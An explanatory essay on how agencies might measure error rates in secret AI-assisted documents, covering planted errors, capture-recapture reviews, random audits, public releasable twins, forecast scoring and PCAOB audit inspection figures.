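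Planted errors can therefore make checkers look better than they are. If the agency's reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but only half of the real ones, finding 14 real errors means there were 28, not 20. This problem arises at airports partly because the pictures aren't always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had officers rate 600 of them and estimated that 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene. Officers described one unlikely scene in which a gun lay on top of a small purse. Officers may also recognise pictures they have seen before.

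Planting realistic errors in documents is also hard. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first batch was far too easy for the models, so he made later ones subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system then caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. An agency that planted only invented facts would never learn that its AI checker was weak at spotting omissions.

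The result also depends heavily on the model and on how blatant the errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Most of the AI reviewers caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. An agency should therefore calculate a separate detection rate for each kind of error, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. It should also include some clean documents, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, to measure how often the checker raises false alarms.

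People who check AI drafts can let many errors through. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to Epocrates, the doctors submitted between 35% and 45% of the faulty replies unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors properly. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error in it, according to Medical Economics. The simulation was small, but it tested a type of confidential document that doctors already write with AI.

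Planting errors might also improve the checking. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and airports project fake threats partly to keep officers alert. Planted errors could do the same for a supervisor who has just traced 40 correct statements in a row. But someone might act on a planted error. When an airport officer reports a projected gun, she learns at once from the machine that it was fake, and she has to look at the bag again without it. An agency would need to plant errors only in copies, or hold each document back until someone had removed them all.

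### Two separate reviews

Two people check the same documents without talking to each other. The first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, so she seems to catch about half of the errors. If her 15 are half of the total, there are 30 errors:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so they probably missed five. An agency can use this method on real documents without planting errors in them.

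Biologists devised this method to count animals. C. G. J. Petersen used it for fish in 1896 and Frederick Lincoln for waterfowl in 1930, according to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012). Software engineers later adopted it to estimate how many defects remained after an inspection. In early work described in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of software plans. They couldn't check their estimates at the time because they didn't know the true number of defects, and a secret agency would have the same problem.

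The estimate is too low if both reviewers have the same blind spot. For example, the documents might contain another 20 errors that neither reviewer can see because both are sure that the foreign factory makes weapons. The reviewers would still find 20 and 15 errors with 10 in common, and the formula would still give 30. The true total would be 50, but they couldn't tell that from their figures. The same problem occurs in medicine. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that hospital records and disease registers often depend on the same doctors, so comparing the two is likely to underestimate the number of cases. It recommends at least three sources.

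False alarms have the opposite effect. If five of the first reviewer's 20 "errors" are correct statements, and the second reviewer rightly left them alone, the estimate should be about 23 instead of 30. Someone therefore has to confirm each error before calculating the estimate. The estimate is also unreliable when the reviewers find few of the same errors. If these two had only five in common, the estimate would be 60. Webster and Kemp found that the standard formulas often underestimate the total even when the searches are independent.

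An agency has to plan for this method in advance. The Justice Department's auditors and the FBI's lawyers both checked the same 29 surveillance applications, but the lawyers apparently had the auditors' notes, so the overlap in their findings can't show how many errors both groups missed. Two AI checkers could do the two reviews cheaply, but if both tend to miss omissions, the estimate will leave out most of them.

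### Random deep audits

If auditors pick 300 of the agency's AI-assisted documents at random, trace every statement to its evidence and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that less than about 1% of the agency's documents contain errors. If 1% did, the chance of picking 300 without errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. When auditors find no errors, dividing three by the number of documents checked gives approximately the same limit. If the agency writes 20,000 such documents a year, as many as 200 of them could still contain errors.

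This is a good result for the agency, but getting it takes a lot of staff time. If each document takes two working days to check, checking 300 will occupy nearly three people for a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 documents.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors never miss an error. If they would notice only half of the faulty documents, finding none in 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. The agency could plant errors in the sample to measure how many its auditors catch. Judging the quality of an analysis is harder than finding errors. Marcoci and colleagues tested whether people could apply the American tradecraft standards consistently. Single raters did poorly, and a reliable assessment took at least three, according to *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*.

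A random sample has to come from all the documents. If officials may withhold those they consider too sensitive, or can't find the files for some of them, the error rate doesn't cover the missing ones. The overall rate can also be low even when errors are common in one subset of documents. A translation tool that fails only on one rare dialect might cause no errors in the 300 sampled documents, yet be wrong in nearly every report on one armed group.

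### Public twins

A *public twin* is releasable material that an agency puts through the same AI tool and checks as its secret documents. The agency might use its tool to write 200 reports from foreign newspapers and old cables due for release, have its usual staff review them, and publish them with their sources. If outside readers find serious errors in 12 of them, the serious error rate is at least 6%. If secret reports have the same rate, about 300 out of 5,000 would contain serious errors.

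Of the four methods, only this one brings back readers whom nobody selected. An outsider like Chris Rudge could notice a kind of mistake that the agency had never thought to plant or look for, and the agency could then search its secret documents for similar mistakes.

The twin will look better than the secret documents if staff take more care over text they expect to publish. The agency could reduce this effect by not telling them which reports it will release. The AI may also do better on public material because its training covered the subject. Zubeldia and colleagues found signs of this. Their own system, which has to retrieve and read the papers that an article cites, caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the other models' training had already covered that literature.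 No model will have been trained on last week's intercepts, so a twin about the Cuban missile crisis would probably understate the AI's error rate on them. Newly released files on an obscure subject would make a fairer test.

### Scoring secret forecasts

Forecasts are easier to check than other statements because people without access to the secret evidence can see whether the event happened. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from internal Canadian intelligence reports. Fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa wrote the forecasts between 2005 and 2011, long before chatbots. The analysts' division gave most of its forecasts a numerical probability but left the numbers out of the finished reports, so the study was possible only because someone had kept the internal versions.

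Two experts from outside the division worked out what had happened in each case. The analysts had put 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%. Their main fault was being too cautious, as events they called probable happened more often than they expected. Nobody could have found this error without comparing the forecasts with the outcomes, and Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple adjustment to the numbers would remove most of it.

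The score covers only part of what the analysts wrote. Many of the reports' 3,881 judgments explained events instead of predicting them, and about a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score. Leaving out the vague forecasts probably didn't create the good result, because the average score stayed good when the researchers counted them as partly right. Barnes had also worked in the intelligence unit, according to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014). Mandel and Barnes later examined 3,622 more forecasts, of which they could score 2,013, and again found them accurate, according to the abstract of *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*.

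Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspected that the questions were easy. The analysts had been both almost certain and right more than half the time, and experts rated the questions' difficulty only after the outcomes were known. A good score for predicting that two countries won't go to war in the next six months may not mean much. Tetlock and Mellers compared the Canadians with teams in a large forecasting tournament, sponsored by an American intelligence research agency and won by Tetlock and Mellers's own group. The best teams had similar scores over similar periods. The tournament works a little like a public twin, but the comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions.

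Forecasts that use only words are harder to score. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had readers estimate the probability that an intelligence report implied. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions about what would happen.

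Even a perfect score for predictions would leave many errors undetected. An analyst who misquotes an intercept may still predict the right outcome, and public evidence may never clearly confirm or refute statements about the present, such as what a factory makes.

### Published error rates for company auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit American public companies. Its inspectors read the auditors' confidential working papers, and the law requires it to publish reports on what they find. The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still be right in such cases, so this is closer to counting faulty source files than false statements.

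The latest reports came out on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

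The first four firms, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8% in 2025. Inspectors looked at 64 audits at each firm, so the gap between Deloitte and PwC is about three audits and could easily be chance. The PCAOB chooses most of the audits because they look risky, so the figures don't describe a typical audit. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, adds that the findings aren't meant as a full assessment of a firm. Audits of brokerage firms did much worse, with faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

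The Big Four's audits may not have improved as much as their inspection results suggest. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, estimates that their combined rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. It puts the odds that chance alone explains the latest drop at one in 14,000. EY credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. But the government has also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and audit firms can challenge findings in private before the public sees them. The idea that the regulator has become softer is speculation, as the post acknowledges, because the law keeps the inspection process secret.

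The same doubt would apply to any error rate an intelligence agency published. Outsiders who saw a rate of 8% couldn't tell whether the documents had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient. The agency could help by also publishing the share of planted errors that its inspectors caught. If both rates fell in the same year, the documents probably hadn't improved much.

### Should agencies publish their error rates?

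Publishing an error rate would restore some of the benefits of public scrutiny. Congress could ask why one agency's rate was three times another's, and officials who read secret reports would know how far to trust them. Managers would have a reason to care about errors that no outsider could find individually. Statisticians could criticise the way the agency chose its sample. But publishing a rate wouldn't correct any particular document, and the subject of a false report still wouldn't learn that it exists.

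Publication can also push people to fix what inspectors find. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for 12 months, then publishes them if the firm hasn't dealt with them. It published criticisms from two reports on 1 September (PCAOB, 2026). Findings that stay secret have no such deadline. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checks, hadn't responded to a classified red-team report five months after receiving it.

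When people's careers depend on a rate, they will find ways to improve it without improving their work. European airport officers who score too low on projected threats have to retrain, which gives them a reason to learn what the fake pictures look like. In 2006, TSA officials told airport staff how undercover testers were operating and even described one of them, according to Defense Daily. An agency with errors in 40 of its 1,000 reports could cut its error rate from 4% to 2% by adding 1,000 short, routine reports with no mistakes. It could also reclassify some errors as matters of style. Someone outside the agency should define what counts as an error, choose the sample, and give separate figures for important documents.

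Security agencies may refuse to publish anything, sometimes for good reasons. When the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tested American airport checkpoints, the public summary said that the tests had found vulnerabilities but that the results were classified (DHS OIG, 2017). A source told ABC News that the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to Fortune (2017). GAO's *Aviation Security* also leaves out the results of covert tests. Keeping these results secret makes sense because they could help smugglers estimate their odds of getting a gun through a checkpoint.

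This argument is weaker for documents. A foreign government gains little from knowing that 3% of an agency's reports contain a material error, but it could gain a lot from knowing that the agency's software mistranslates a particular dialect. The agency could publish the overall rate and keep that detail secret. Agencies also have less respectable reasons for refusing to publish. Mandel and Barnes suggest that intelligence organisations may be nervous about what a scorecard would reveal, and police forces won't want defence lawyers quoting their error rates in court.

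It is unclear whether any agency publishes an error rate for its AI-assisted secret documents. The inspector general's report on AI chat tools at Veterans Affairs doesn't give one, and neither does the public summary of the audit of AI at the NSA.
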